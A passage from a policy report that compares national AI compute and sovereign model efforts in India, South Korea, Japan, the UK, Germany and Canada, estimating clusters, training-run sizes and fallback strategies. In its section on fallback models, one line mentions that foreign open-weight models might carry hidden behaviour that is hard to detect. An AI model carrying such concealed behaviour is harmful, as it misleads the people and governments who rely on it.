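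The point about data is weaker than it was, because foreign companies now produce Indian-language text in bulk. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes how Nvidia translated English documents to generate about 2.83 trillion tokens in 22 Indian languages, then trained its own open model further on such text. Translations of English pages contain little of what Indians write about India, so original text and speech are still valuable, but they are slow to collect. A government campaign that asked volunteers for voice samples had produced fewer than 80,000 usable ones, according to the Centre for Society and Policy.

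Small models are already useful in public services. The agency behind Aadhaar, India's digital identity system, runs Sarvam's technology on its own premises for voice feedback and fraud alerts in ten languages. CNAS finds that other countries' national models trained from scratch lag far behind the frontier, but some are good enough for particular jobs.

Srinivasan (2026) argues in *Why India Needs AI Sovereignty* that India must be a country that "cannot be switched off", but doesn't have to win the model race. A downloaded foreign model would meet much of that need, since its maker can't withdraw it. Sarvam seems to have reached a similar conclusion. In November 2026 it announced a service for running open-weight models, several of them Chinese, and critics asked why a company with subsidised chips was building a business on foreign models. In *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI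 Industry?*, Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan call the question legitimate but put more of the blame on the government, which they think has backed a few champions without creating an industry around them. Sarvam's service makes commercial sense because, outside Indian-language work, customers who can run a better model for free have little reason to choose a weaker Indian one.

Goal A would take little of the money the two camps are competing for. At the mission's monthly H100 price, the final run in 2030 would cost about $7 million if efficiency triples each year. Five times that, to cover experiments, is still only about 3% of the mission's budget, which leaves plenty for language data. Goal B (staying a year behind the leaders) would force India to choose. Even if the leaders' runs grow slowly, renting enough chips for one final run would cost about $2.8 billion at today's price, more than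 twice the mission's entire budget.

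## South Korea: state-bought chips and national model builders

South Korea's government buys chips, has Korean cloud companies run them and lends some to teams competing to build a national model, whereas India's subsidises researchers who rent chips from private companies. By November 2026 the South Korean government had secured the equivalent of about 21,000 Nvidia B200 chips. A B200 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so this comes to roughly 48,000 H100-equivalents, close to the cautious allowance of 50,000 for goal A (matching the best models of late 2026).

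Very little of this has gone into national models. The government seems to have lent each team about 1,000 chips. In 2026 it decided that the contest alone would not get the country to the frontier, and it now plans a second, much larger project.

### The 260,000 Nvidia chips

In October 2025 Nvidia promised more than 260,000 chips to the South Korean government and four companies. *Gov't says Nvidia's Korea pledges remain intact despite Jensen Huang's exit* (Nam, 2026) lists each buyer's share, and TechInformed describes what the buyers want the chips for. For the table, we assume that every chip is as fast as a B200.

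| Buyer | Chips | H100-equivalents | Stated use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | 50,000 | 115,000 | Public computing centre and Korean clouds |
| Samsung Electronics | 50,000 | 115,000 | Chip manufacturing |
| SK Group | 50,000 | 115,000 | Its own "AI factory" and a cloud for industry |
| Hyundai Motor Group | 50,000 | 115,000 | Training and running models with Nvidia |
| Naver Cloud | 60,000 | 138,000 | Expanding its computing capacity |

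The 260,000 chips are equivalent to about 600,000 H100s, as many as SpaceXAI was using at the end of 2025. In one cluster, they could finish a 10^26 FLOP training run in five days. But they will be split among five owners, and Samsung and Hyundai want theirs mainly to make better chips and cars. The government has set aside about 1,000 chips for each of three teams building national language models and 10,000 for the new project, equal to 5% of the 260,000. Naver and SK also build language models, so the share used for language models is probably larger.

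Deliveries are well behind the headline number. CNA's *South Korea says Nvidia issues won't affect contracted GPU supplies* (2026) reports that 10,000 of the government's chips had arrived and were in use by early November. A few days later, the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said the government had "secured" 21,000 B200-equivalents, which may include chips still on order. Bae expects the rest by early 2027, but the National AI Computing Center, which is supposed to supply 15,000 of the government's 50,000 chips, won't be finished until 2028.

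Jensen Huang's resignation as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026 raised doubts about the remaining deliveries. The ministry met Nvidia the day after he resigned and reported that the plan had not changed. The next day, Elon Musk wrote that many of Huang's deals were handshake deals and that at least some would be lost. The risk seems small for chips the government has already contracted for, but greater for companies that relied on a verbal promise.

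The state's chips do well on the control test. For its 2026 purchase, the government set aside about 2 trillion won ($1.5 billion) for 10,000 chips, including some of Nvidia's new Vera Rubins. Unlike the year before, it let foreign companies bid to run them, according to *'블랙웰' 넘어 '베라루빈'까지... 정부, 2조원 규모 GPU 인프라 강화사업 공고* (최, 2026). *정부, 초당 '3경 5000조번 연산' 베라루빈 등 최신 GPU 1만장 공급* (최, 2026) reports that the three winners were all Korean companies, Naver Cloud, Samsung SDS and Elice Group. The operators are therefore subject to Korean law, and the country doesn't need an American licence to import the chips. Nvidia bought 4.13% of Naver in November for about $1 billion, but a stake that small gives it little say over what runs on Naver's machines.

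The chips are spread across several sites, which is a weakness for frontier-scale training. NVIDIA (2025) names NHN Cloud, Kakao and Naver Cloud as hosts for the government's share, in addition to the computing centre. If the 21,000 B200-equivalents were in one cluster, they could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in two months. Because they are split among five or six operators, they suit many small users much better than a single large one.

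### The National AI Computing Center

South Korea's best chance of a large public cluster is the National AI Computing Center, which the government and its partners began building in August 2026 at the Solaseado development in Haenam county, on the south-west coast. *과기정통부, 국가 AI 컴퓨팅센터 첫 삽…2028년 GPU 1만5000장 구축* (서, 2026) reports a target of 15,000 advanced AI chips by 2028. If those were B200s, they would have the computing power of 34,500 H100s, the same as Mistral's order in France, and could finish a 10^26 FLOP run in 84 days, though chips bought in 2027 or 2028 should be faster.

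A company called KOACC will build and run the centre. The government, a state-backed investment fund and a consortium led by Samsung SDS set it up in June 2026. The consortium also includes Naver Cloud, Kakao, Samsung Electronics and the telecom company KT. Every organisation with a known stake in KOACC is Korean, so no foreign company would hold the administrator credentials.

Samsung SDS's consortium was the only bidder for the National AI Computing Center in the autumn 2025 tender (안, 2026, *해남서 '국가AI컴퓨팅센터' 착공⋯AI고속도로 구축 본격화*). The total cost is 2.5 trillion won, or about $1.9 billion (박, 2026, *'AI 고속도로' 깐다…삼성SDS 주도 국가AI컴퓨팅센터 착공*). At the time of the groundbreaking, KOACC had applied to the national power company for electricity and was still laying water pipes. It plans to install some chips in an existing Samsung SDS data centre in 2027 so that users don't have to wait for the building.

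The centre's purpose may be a bigger obstacle to a national training run than its construction. It will sell computing time at reasonable prices to companies, universities and research institutes, and it needs their fees to cover its costs. A run that used most of the chips for three months would leave these customers with little computing time. The government could use its stake in KOACC to negotiate an exception, preferably before the other users sign contracts.

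### The contest to build a national model

In June 2025 the science ministry launched a contest to build South Korea's best AI model. The ministry chose five teams, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage, Naver Cloud and NC AI, which belongs to the game developer NCSoft. The teams had to train their models from scratch instead of adapting foreign ones, and the ministry planned to eliminate some teams at each stage.

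That rule soon led to disputes. Naver Cloud's model used an image-processing component from Qwen, an open-weight model made by the Chinese company Alibaba. Critics also accused Upstage of reusing a Chinese model, which Upstage denied, showing its training records in response. In January 2026 the ministry eliminated NC AI and Naver Cloud, the latter partly because of the borrowed component. It then admitted a start-up, Motif Technologies, to fill a vacant place.

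Eliminating Naver did little to make South Korea more independent, since Alibaba can't take back parameters that Naver has already downloaded. A better reason for a rule against using foreign parameters is that teams need practice at pretraining. Humain's engineers get little of it because they build on foreign models. Naver still got most of that practice, though, because it had borrowed only the image component.

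Four teams reached the second evaluation, in August 2026. Lee (2026), in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut in national AI*, reports the results:

| Team | Model | What the ministry praised | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LG AI Research | K-EXAONE 2.0 | Reliability and risk management | Advanced |
| SK Telecom | A.X K2 | Mathematics, Korean and commercial use | Advanced |
| Upstage | Solar Open2 | Use in the Daum web portal, work with Korean chips | Advanced |
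| Motif Technologies | Motif 3 | Results on international tests | Eliminated |

The ministry eliminated the team behind Motif 3, the model with the best independent score of the four. Motif 3 scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's index of model ability, tenth in the world and the highest at the time for any model from outside the United States and China. The ministry disclosed only that the other three teams' models scored above 31. The UAE's K2 Horizon scored 31, but Artificial Analysis revises its index from time to time, so scores from different months may not be comparable.

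Motif lost because test results counted for only 40 of the 100 points. Experts awarded 35 and users 25, and Motif did worse on practical use. This scoring is a reasonable way to choose a model for offices and web portals but a poor way to find the team most likely to reach the frontier. The scores were also close, with the best and worst teams 4 points apart on tests, 2.4 with experts and 5 with users. A different team led each category.

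### How much computation the teams use

SK Telecom's earlier model, A.X K1, is the easiest to estimate. CNAS lists 519 billion parameters, of which the model uses 33 billion for any one token, and about 10 trillion tokens of training text. The rule of thumb for pretraining gives

6 × 33 billion × 10 trillion ≈ 2×10^24 FLOP

This is nearly three times the training compute of Sarvam's larger model in India, half that of the UAE's Falcon 180B in 2023, and 1/250 of the 5×10^26 FLOP assumed for a top run in late 2026.

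SK Telecom trained A.X K1 on its own chips, not the state's. It started with 1,024 Nvidia H200s, which are about as fast as H100s, and expanded to 1,536 over roughly 73 days of pretraining. At 40% utilisation, the chips would have performed between 2.6×10^24 and 3.9×10^24 FLOP. The compute actually used to train the model implies utilisation of 20–31%. SK Telecom also trained in 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the chips' maximum speed, so it used only 10–15% of the speed available. A more experienced team could perhaps have trained the same model in half the time.

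A.X K2, the successor to A.X K1, has 688 billion parameters and scored 32 percentage points higher on average across 14 tests, according to 안 and 서 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것*. In the same article, LG AI Research's co-head, Lim Woo-hyung, calls a much larger model unavoidable because small ones can't close the gap with the global leaders. Anthropic's experience suggests that better algorithms now matter more than size, but Anthropic trains with far more computation than any Korean team seems to have used, so LG may well be right that its model is still too small.

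The government has offered few of its own chips, with around 768 B200s in the first half of 2026 and about 1,000 in the second. These figures are probably per team, since the plan for 2027 is 1,000 for each of the two finalists. A thousand B200s could perform 7×10^24 FLOP in 90 days and would need almost three and a half years to reach 10^26. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, they would just about cover the final run for goal A in 2030 but leave no compute for experiments.

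### The 95% target and the new frontier project

The contest's official target was a language model with at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. A percentage is an awkward target because whether a model meets it depends so much on the test. The UAE's K2 Horizon, for example, reaches 96% of Claude Sonnet 5's score in graduate-level science but only about half its score in research-level physics.

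The leaders also kept improving. After Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos in April 2026, officials began to admit that the contest's original goal had become harder to reach. *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026) reports that Bae himself described the contest's evaluation system as "lagging behind global standards". Han Dong-hoon, an independent member of parliament, replied that American and Chinese AI was already advancing when the contest began, and that South Korea lacked a strategy. Han is right that the government could have foreseen that the leaders would keep improving. But 1,000 chips per team would have been too few even in 2025, so a better-designed contest would also have failed to reach 95%.

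In October the ministry announced a separate frontier project. The government plans to invest 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion), nearly three times the budget of India's five-year AI mission. Of this, 3.9 trillion won would buy 10,000 Vera Rubin chips and 800 billion won would pay for training data (Nam 2026, *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*). Companies that take part must match the government's investment. President Lee Jae Myung's 2027 budget plan includes this money and about $16 billion more for AI, chips and data centres (Stan 2026, *‘We will invest 21.3 trillion won’*).

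The budget is about $290,000 per chip, nearly five times what Mistral pays for a GB300. A Vera Rubin is faster and more expensive than a GB300, but not by that much, so the money presumably also covers servers, networking and perhaps several years of power and operation.

Korean headlines give the chips' advertised speed as 35 quadrillion operations a second, 35 times the H100 speed used in this report. But that figure is for 4-bit arithmetic, which is much less precise than 16-bit. In 16-bit, a Vera Rubin is probably about four times as fast as an H100, so 10,000 of them would equal about 40,000 H100s and finish a 10^26 FLOP run in about 72 days. Even if they were no faster than GB300s, the run would take under four months. If the companies' matching money bought another 10,000 chips, the project would meet even the cautious allowance for goal A.

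Its stated aim is to compete with the leading Chinese open-weight models. If those models stay less than a year behind the American leaders, this is at least as hard as goal B (staying a year behind). The number of chips needed depends on how fast the leaders' training runs grow. If they grow 2.5× a year, the final run alone would take about 840,000 H100-equivalents, more computing power than all 260,000 Nvidia chips have together. If the leaders' runs stay near 10^26 FLOP, as Anthropic's Jared Kaplan thinks possible, a follower whose methods are three times as efficient as the leaders' were a year earlier would need only about 10,000 H100-equivalents for the final run.

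The project would give the state unusual control. The government plans to take equity, possibly in a new company created for the project, and could own around half if private investors only match its money. India's government, by comparison, will own 1–2% of Sarvam. A half-owner can insist that the chips stay on one long training run, which a government that only pays subsidies usually can't.

However, the project was still a plan in early December. The ministry wants to invite applications once parliament passes the budget and choose the companies around February 2027, according to 이 (2026), *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다*. The old contest will continue, with two finalists due to be chosen that same month and more emphasis on models for particular industries.

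Some experts doubt that South Korea needs both the contest and the new project. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University argues that companies and public bodies will choose the frontier model if it succeeds (Lee, 2026, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*). This is a good argument about general-purpose models, but it assumes that the frontier model will succeed. The contest provides a fallback if it doesn't, and needs much less computing power, because its 2,000 chips in 2027 are a fifth as many as the new project's and much slower. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University makes the more important criticism that the government hasn't defined what it wants to achieve or by when.

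### Memory chips as bargaining power

An AI processor can work only as fast as memory supplies it with data. High-bandwidth memory delivers data many times faster than ordinary memory because its thin chips are stacked beside the processor, with thousands of connections between them. Two Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of the world's supply, and the American company Micron makes nearly all the rest.

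Nvidia and South Korea therefore need each other. Nvidia formally announced its cooperation with Samsung on HBM4, a new generation of this memory, alongside the promise of 260,000 chips, according to Asia Business Daily's *Nvidia to Supply Over 250,000 GPUs to Korea*. The Business Times' *Nvidia clinches deals with South Korean giants include SK Group* (2026) reports that Nvidia signed further agreements in June 2026 with SK Group, SK Hynix's parent, and other companies. No public evidence shows that Nvidia promised the chips in exchange for memory. But it has good reason to keep its main memory suppliers happy, and early delivery is very valuable to buyers during a chip shortage.

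South Korea's memory industry helps the country get chips more than it helps it keep control of them. The government doesn't own SK Hynix or Samsung, and both earn a lot from selling memory to Nvidia. Stopping those sales would hurt both companies immediately, while chips that Nvidia has already delivered to American companies would keep working. It would also delay South Korea's own orders, which contain the same memory. Even in a serious dispute with Washington, bargaining over delivery dates and prices is far more believable than an embargo.

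Memory also cannot replace what Nvidia and TSMC provide. It stores a model's parameters and delivers them quickly to the processor, which does the multiplication. Nvidia designs the processor and writes the software that most developers use to train on it, and TSMC manufactures the processor and joins it to the memory. South Korea comes closer to doing all this at home than the other eight candidates, because Samsung also makes advanced processors. However, Samsung's factories have trailed TSMC's in quality, and South Korea would also need a competitive processor design.

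### Rebellions and FuriosaAI

Two Korean start-ups, Rebellions and FuriosaAI, design AI processors. Samsung manufactures Rebellions' chips. FuriosaAI's current chip, RNGD, combines a processor made by TSMC with memory from SK Hynix, so even a Korean design may depend on Taiwan.

Both companies design their chips mainly to run finished models. RNGD has about a quarter of an H100's speed in 8-bit arithmetic. A 10^26 FLOP training run in 90 days would take about 130,000 RNGD chips, even if they reached the same utilisation as H100s. Engineers would first have to adapt their training software and connect far more of these chips than anyone has tried.

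The best use of domestic chips in a national programme is to serve users, which frees up Nvidia chips for other work. OpenAI used about half of its computing power in 2025 to serve users. If a Korean lab with the same split served all its users on domestic chips, it would have twice as many Nvidia chips for research and training.

Korean developers have started working with domestic chipmakers. Upstage is working with FuriosaAI, and Rebellions belongs to SK Telecom's team in the national contest. The National AI Computing Center will have a zone for testing domestic chips and will put those that perform well into commercial service. Nvidia has also agreed to connect Korean chips to its own systems through NVLink, its fast link between processors. This would make the Korean chips easier to sell but also more dependent on Nvidia.

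### Data centres for OpenAI, Amazon and other tenants

Foreign companies are planning data centres in South Korea too, and the control test gives much the same answers as in the Gulf:

- **Amazon and SK Group at Ulsan.** SK helps to build the site, of about 100 megawatts, and Amazon runs its cloud there. A Korean lab could rent chips, but Amazon would hold the credentials. This is hosted compute.
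- **OpenAI with SK and Samsung.** OpenAI agreed in October 2025 to develop one data centre with SK in the south-west and another with Samsung at Pohang. Korean companies would own much of the property and might even own the chips, but OpenAI would decide what runs on the capacity it reserves.

South Korea is better placed than the Gulf states to replace a foreign operator's staff if the operator leaves. Samsung SDS, Naver and SK Telecom already run large clusters of Nvidia chips, so a government that took over the operator's site could find engineers at home. The engineers would still need working credentials and the operator's software, or time to replace both.

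On 28 November 2026 GS Group, a Korean conglomerate, broke ground on a much larger site, a 2.4-gigawatt campus at Donghae on the east coast. The Korea Times' *Lee vows all-out efforts to lead AI race at data center groundbreaking* (2026) puts the cost at up to 120 trillion won, or about $89 billion. At the cost per gigawatt that Epoch AI estimates for Stargate UAE, 2.4 gigawatts would cost about as much, so the sum probably includes chips. The first 1.2 gigawatts, due in 2029, would power about 1.1 million H100-equivalents at today's efficiency. That is more than the final training run for goal B would need if the leaders' runs grow slowly.

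President Lee promised the state's full support and hopes the campus will attract global companies. If those companies reserve all of its computing capacity, Korean labs will benefit little from its Korean ownership. The government could instead make its help with power and permits conditional on the frontier project getting a share of that capacity. A tenth of the first phase would be about 110,000 H100-equivalents, more than twice what the government had secured by November 2026.

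## Japan, the United Kingdom, Germany and Canada

Japan wants to give its national model builder 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips in 2028, almost three times as many as South Korea plans for its frontier project. The United Kingdom, Germany and Canada have nothing comparable. Google owns Britain's best-known AI lab. Canada's Cohere now owns Germany's best-known language-model company, but Cohere's largest government-backed data centre has an American owner.

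The table lists the largest clusters that domestic companies or public bodies run or plan to run. The figures for Munich and Lübbenau are upper limits.

| Cluster | Stage | H100-equivalents | FLOP in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan: Noetra | Due in June 2028 | 110,000 | 3×10^26 |
| Japan: SoftBank's CHIE-4 | Running | 9,200 | 3×10^25 |
| UK: Isambard-AI, Bristol | Running | 5,400 | 1.7×10^25 |
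| Germany: JUPITER, Jülich | Running | 24,000 | 7×10^25 |
| Germany: Deutsche Telekom, Munich | Running | 23,000 | 7×10^25 |
| Germany: Schwarz Group, Lübbenau | Under construction | 180,000 | 6×10^26 |
| Canada: Fir, near Vancouver | Running | 640 | 2×10^24 |

### Japan

Noetra is a new company that will train Japan's national model. SoftBank, Sony, NEC and Honda lead it, and 44 companies and organisations have invested, according to NEC's *Noetra Launches Full-Scale R&D for Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model* (2026). Noetra plans to start building its cluster in April 2027 and to open it in June 2028. NVIDIA (2026) gives the cluster's capacity as 140 megawatts.

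Each Rubin is about four times as fast as an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, so the Rubins could finish a 10^26 FLOP run in 26 days and a 5×10^26 FLOP run in a little over four months. IDC (2026), a consultancy, puts the cluster's 8-bit speed at at least 30 times that of ABCI 3.0, a public machine with about 6,100 H200s. That is equivalent to at least 180,000 H100s.

The site is probably one SoftBank already owns. 台灣產經新聞網's *日本44家巨頭結盟共組「Noetra」，斥資兆圓打造國家級AI平台，確立技術主權！* (2026) places the cluster in Sakai, near Osaka, where SoftBank bought a former Sharp screen factory in 2025. A directory entry, Baxtel's *SoftBank*, lists about 110 exaflops for SoftBank's planned data centre there, which is what 27,500 Rubins would deliver at 16-bit precision. Adding the two projects together would therefore probably count the same chips twice. Fourteen months is a tight schedule, but even a year's delay would leave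 time for several training runs before the end of 2030.

Until then, Noetra will train on machines that Japanese providers operate. SoftBank can offer the most computing power. Its platform passed 10,000 chips in July 2025, with a combined 13.7 exaflops (SoftBank, 2025). The largest part is CHIE-4, a cluster of more than 4,000 Nvidia B200s that came first in Japan and fifth in the world in a ranking of AI computing performance (SoftBank, 2025). In December, SoftBank added 1,224 newer chips, with room for more than 4,000 (SoftBank, 2025). The installed chips are equivalent to about 17,000 H100s, which could finish a 10^26 FLOP run in just under six months if they worked as one cluster. But SoftBank also rents out computing power to customers (SoftBank, 2026).

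Noetra's cluster does well on the control test because a Japanese company would own the chips and use them for its own models. The state has less direct control. 台灣產經新聞網 reports that the government will buy the chips, but The Next Web's *Japan is building a 140MW AI factory for robots* points out that Noetra, a private consortium, is setting up the site. The government's influence comes from its subsidy of up to ¥1 trillion (about $6 billion) through fiscal 2030. Only the first two years of funding are fixed, and officials will review progress annually before releasing the rest.

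Nobody has published the cluster's price. At the cost per megawatt that Epoch AI estimates for Stargate UAE, the cluster would cost about $5.3 billion including chips, which is most of the ¥1 trillion. Noetra's investors may therefore have to pay for much of the research.

Japan has several model builders but no obvious leader. SoftBank's subsidiary SB Intuitions has built a model with about 460 billion parameters, though the commercial version it planned has only 70 billion. Preferred Networks, a Tokyo company that also designs processors, released a new Japanese-language model in June 2026 and has engineers at Noetra. The start-up Sakana AI claims the most impressive results. According to Asia Times, Sakana says its Fugu service beat Anthropic's Fable 5 in some planning and coding tasks. But Fugu works by coordinating other companies' models, so losing access to them would weaken it unless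 open-weight models could replace them. Fugu can also cost up to five times as much as Claude Opus 4.8.

Noetra says it aims to build AI for robots and factories. It wants to start releasing its first model, for language and reasoning, in the fiscal year to March 2027. By fiscal 2028 it wants a model that also handles images, video and audio, and by fiscal 2030 one that understands physical space. Industry minister Ryosei Akazawa sees Japan's advantage in data from elderly care, disaster response, factories and the clean-up at Fukushima. Jiji Press' *Japan to Provide Aid for Domestic AI Development Project* reports that the ministry wants to catch up with the United States and China specifically in models that control robots.

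This aim is a bigger obstacle to goal A (matching the best models of late 2026) than the number of chips, which is more than twice the cautious allowance. A model that learns mostly from video and sensor data may be excellent in a factory but score poorly in coding or science. The reasoning model planned for the first stage is much closer to goal A, and the government could use its annual reviews to make Noetra keep improving that model.

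Other large projects would add little to this. *SoftBank targets AI cloud market with 10GW US rental plan* (Chiang, 2026) reports that SoftBank is setting up an American company to rent out computing power, with a target of 10 gigawatts in the United States. That is about seventy times the capacity of Noetra's cluster. Telecompaper's *Mubadala considers JPY 1 trillion investment in new Akita AI data centre* reports that Abu Dhabi's Mubadala is considering a 500-megawatt site in Akita, in northern Japan. The ¥1 trillion investment would pay for about a third of the site if chips cost as much as at Stargate UAE.

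Japan is also trying to make advanced chips through Rapidus, a state-backed company in Hokkaido that aims to start mass-producing 2-nanometre chips in 2027 with technology from IBM. Rapidus has received more public money than Noetra is likely to get. But it will manufacture processors that others design, and Japan has no competitive design for training AI models. Preferred Networks expects its next processors in 2027 and plans to test them with Toyota on robots, which involves running finished models rather than training new ones. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) recommends supporting Rapidus where this is technically and commercially realistic, but does not expect it to close the gap in computing power. Even if Rapidus keeps to its schedule, Noetra will almost certainly still be training on Nvidia chips in 2030.

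### The United Kingdom

Britain's public AI Research Resource lets researchers use a few supercomputers for free. The largest, Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips about as fast as H100s and would take about seventeen months to complete a 10^26 FLOP run. In 2025 the government promised to expand the resource twentyfold by 2030, which would bring it to roughly 110,000 H100-equivalents, as many as Noetra.

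The government set aside about £1 billion ($1.3 billion) for this computing resource. Epoch AI puts the cost of the first phase of Stargate UAE at about $30,000 per H100-equivalent. At that price, the money would buy some 44,000 H100-equivalents. Falling prices could close much of the gap by 2030. The bigger difficulty is that the resource is spread across several sites and serves many universities and start-ups. A national training run would need one large machine and a change in the rules.

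Private companies have announced larger clusters. Some are in "AI growth zones", areas where the government offers faster planning decisions and help with grid connections. In September 2025 the British company Nscale and Microsoft announced a cluster of about 23,000 GB300s, equivalent to 58,000 H100s, in Loughton, near London. At the same time, OpenAI, Nvidia and Nscale announced Stargate UK, with up to 8,000 chips at first and perhaps 31,000 later, partly in the north-east growth zone. Although Nscale is British, Microsoft and OpenAI would be the customers, so they would decide what runs on the chips.

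Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and its researchers there help build Gemini, one of the world's best models. But Google has owned the company since 2014, and it owns Gemini's parameters and most of the 1.6 million H100-equivalents DeepMind was using at the end of 2025. The British government could try to hire these researchers for a national lab, but it couldn't order them to train a model like Gemini for Britain.

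No British-owned company seems to train general-purpose models on Mistral's scale. The government considered paying for such a model in 2023, but its Foundation Model Taskforce decided that a "BritGPT" would be a poor use of taxpayers' money, according to *Against Comparative Advantage*, an essay by a former taskforce member. The government has since created a Sovereign AI Unit with up to £500 million, mainly to back British companies.

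The British government's stated aim is secure access to computing power, whoever owns it. Chatham House describes three tiers in the government's plan: computers that the state owns or allocates, private ones on British soil, and foreign ones available through partners. Chatham House considers fully homegrown AI economically and practically unrealistic for Britain. This is probably right for goals B and C (staying a year behind the leaders, or matching them), but the expanded research resource would be big enough for goal A.

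### Germany

JUPITER, a public supercomputer at Jülich in western Germany, has about 24,000 chips of the same type used in Isambard-AI. Using all of them, it could finish a 10^26 FLOP run in four months. Such a run would displace most other projects, as on France's Jean Zay. JUPITER cost about €500 million, and the EU paid half, so German researchers share it with the rest of Europe.

Deutsche Telekom's industrial cloud in Munich is easier to direct because the German state and its development bank own more than a quarter of the company, which runs the cloud itself. Deutsche Telekom opened it with Nvidia in early 2026 at a cost of about €1 billion. It has up to 10,000 chips, but some are graphics processors for simulations, so its computing power is below the 23,000 H100-equivalents in the table. Its main customers are manufacturers that want to simulate products and train robots.

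Germany's largest AI site could soon belong to the Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chain Lidl. In November 2025 Schwarz began building an €11 billion data centre at Lübbenau, south-east of Berlin. The site has a 200-megawatt power connection and room for up to 100,000 AI chips, and the first phase is due at the end of 2027. Schwarz plans to use it for its own business and its cloud customers. If it filled the site with AI chips, Germany would have more nationally owned compute in one place than Noetra will have, but Schwarz hasn't promised to do that.

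Germany has fallen further behind in models. Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg was its best-known developer of language models until Cohere acquired it in 2026. The main public effort is now the Sovereign Open Source Foundation Model Initiative (SOOFI), in which universities and companies want to train a model with about 100 billion parameters. The economy ministry contributed around €20 million. The project has rented more than 1,000 B200s in the Munich cloud, about as many as South Korea's government lends each team in its contest.

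As in South Korea, that many chips would just about cover the final run for goal A in 2030 if algorithmic efficiency triples each year. SOOFI would also need better methods and several times as many chips for experiments, both of which seem within Germany's reach. The government's stated aims are broader. Its 2018 strategy called for AI "made in Germany" or made in Europe, and the government has put €5 billion into a package that Chatham House links mainly to existing industrial strengths and cooperation within the EU.

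### Canada

Canada has the strongest model builder of these four countries, but the fewest chips under public control. The Fir supercomputer, at Simon Fraser University near Vancouver, has 640 H100s, less than half as many as Jean Zay. The university owns Fir and shares its chips among researchers across the country.

Canada's Sovereign AI Compute Strategy, announced in 2024, is worth C$2 billion, or about $1.4 billion. Up to C$1 billion is for public machines, C$700 million is for private data centres, and C$300 million is to help companies rent chips. The public share includes C$705 million for a new supercomputer. At $30,000 each, that sum would buy about 17,000 H100-equivalents, which is more than the basic allowance for goal A.

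The first large grant from the private share went to the Canadian lab Cohere, which received up to C$240 million towards computing power at a new data centre in Cambridge, Ontario, owned by the American cloud company CoreWeave. At the price OpenAI paid in 2025, the grant would cover renting 11,000 H100-equivalents for a year, just enough for a 10^26 FLOP run within the nine-month limit. Because CoreWeave also owns and operates the chips, Cohere's position in a dispute with Washington is weaker than Mistral's in France.

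Cohere sells models to businesses and governments and has never put much effort into matching the leaders. Its Command A, released in March 2025, has 111 billion parameters and can run on just two chips. Assuming Cohere trained it on 15 trillion tokens, pretraining took about 10^25 FLOP, similar to Mistral Large 4. With Aleph Alpha, Cohere gained German engineers and customers.

Canada's stated aim is economic growth. Chatham House describes the strategy as a response to high costs and a shortage of domestic computing power, and it doesn't mention a national frontier model. Cohere could probably train a model for goal A if it had the new public machine to itself, but the government designed the programme to serve many users.

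### The case for a fallback model

None of these governments is clearly aiming for the frontier. They might still want a weaker general-purpose model as insurance against losing access to American ones. *Against Comparative Advantage* makes this argument at length.

It starts from the claim that countries need frontier AI in any field where they compete, such as defence or finance, because a small lead can decide the outcome. They can't be sure of getting it from American companies, which already restrict some of their strongest models for safety reasons. Access has also become a diplomatic favour. The American treasury secretary reportedly told the Japanese government during a visit that selected Japanese banks would get access to Anthropic's Mythos. The June 2026 cut-off began with an American directive that barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Brookings explains that Anthropic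 couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls.

The essay argues that open-weight models, the obvious alternative, are also unreliable. Companies may stop releasing them as training gets more expensive, and Alibaba has already kept its two latest Qwen models closed. American developers hold back their best models, and Chinese models might contain hidden behaviour that nobody knows how to detect reliably.

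The essay proposes a state-backed lab, supported by domestic companies, that tries to improve on the best open-weight models without trying to match the closed ones. A country would keep using American AI while it could and switch to its own model if access became severely limited. Having its own model would also strengthen its bargaining position, because American companies couldn't charge as much for something it could partly replace. Many governments are already doing something similar. In June 2026, CNAS counted 21 national projects that train models below the frontier from scratch, more than twice as many as at the end of 2024.

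The essay cites the South Korean steelmaker POSCO as evidence that latecomers can compete. The World Bank advised against the project in 1969 because the country had no iron ore and little demand for steel. By 1981 the bank was calling POSCO the world's most efficient producer. But the comparison is weaker than it looks, because steel changes slowly enough for a modern mill to stay useful for decades, while a language model can fall behind within months.

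A fallback therefore loses much of its value as the leaders advance, and loses it fastest in the fields the essay emphasizes most. A bank defending itself with a four-year-old model is vulnerable to an attacker who has the latest one. The leaders' progress matters much less for translating documents or answering questions about pensions, since a model that can do these jobs today will still be able to do them in 2030.

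A country can keep its fallback model up to date by training new versions, but the cost rises steeply the closer it tries to stay to the leaders. The table is again based on the assumption that each year the leaders' training runs grow 2.5× and algorithmic efficiency triples.

| How far behind the leaders in late 2030 | Final run (FLOP) | H100-equivalents for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| One year (goal B) | 3×10^27 | 840,000 |
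| Two years | 3×10^26 | 110,000 |
| Three years | 5×10^25 | 15,000 |
| Four years (goal A) | 6×10^24 | 2,000 |

Each additional year behind the frontier reduces the computing power needed by a factor of 7.5. Noetra's whole cluster would be just enough to train a model two years behind, leaving no capacity for experiments. Training a model three years behind looks feasible for Japan and perhaps for Germany, and for Britain if it expands its research resource as promised. Canada would need its new supercomputer to do the same.

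A domestic fallback model also has to be better than the models anyone can download for free. Brookings notes that Chinese open-weight models close to the frontier cost very little, which makes it hard to justify spending heavily on another general-purpose model. It suggests keeping open-weight models as the fallback and adapting them where this is safe. If a Japanese model were two years behind the leaders and a free Chinese model only one year behind, the Japanese model would give Tokyo little extra bargaining power over American companies, unless Tokyo refused to use Chinese AI at all.

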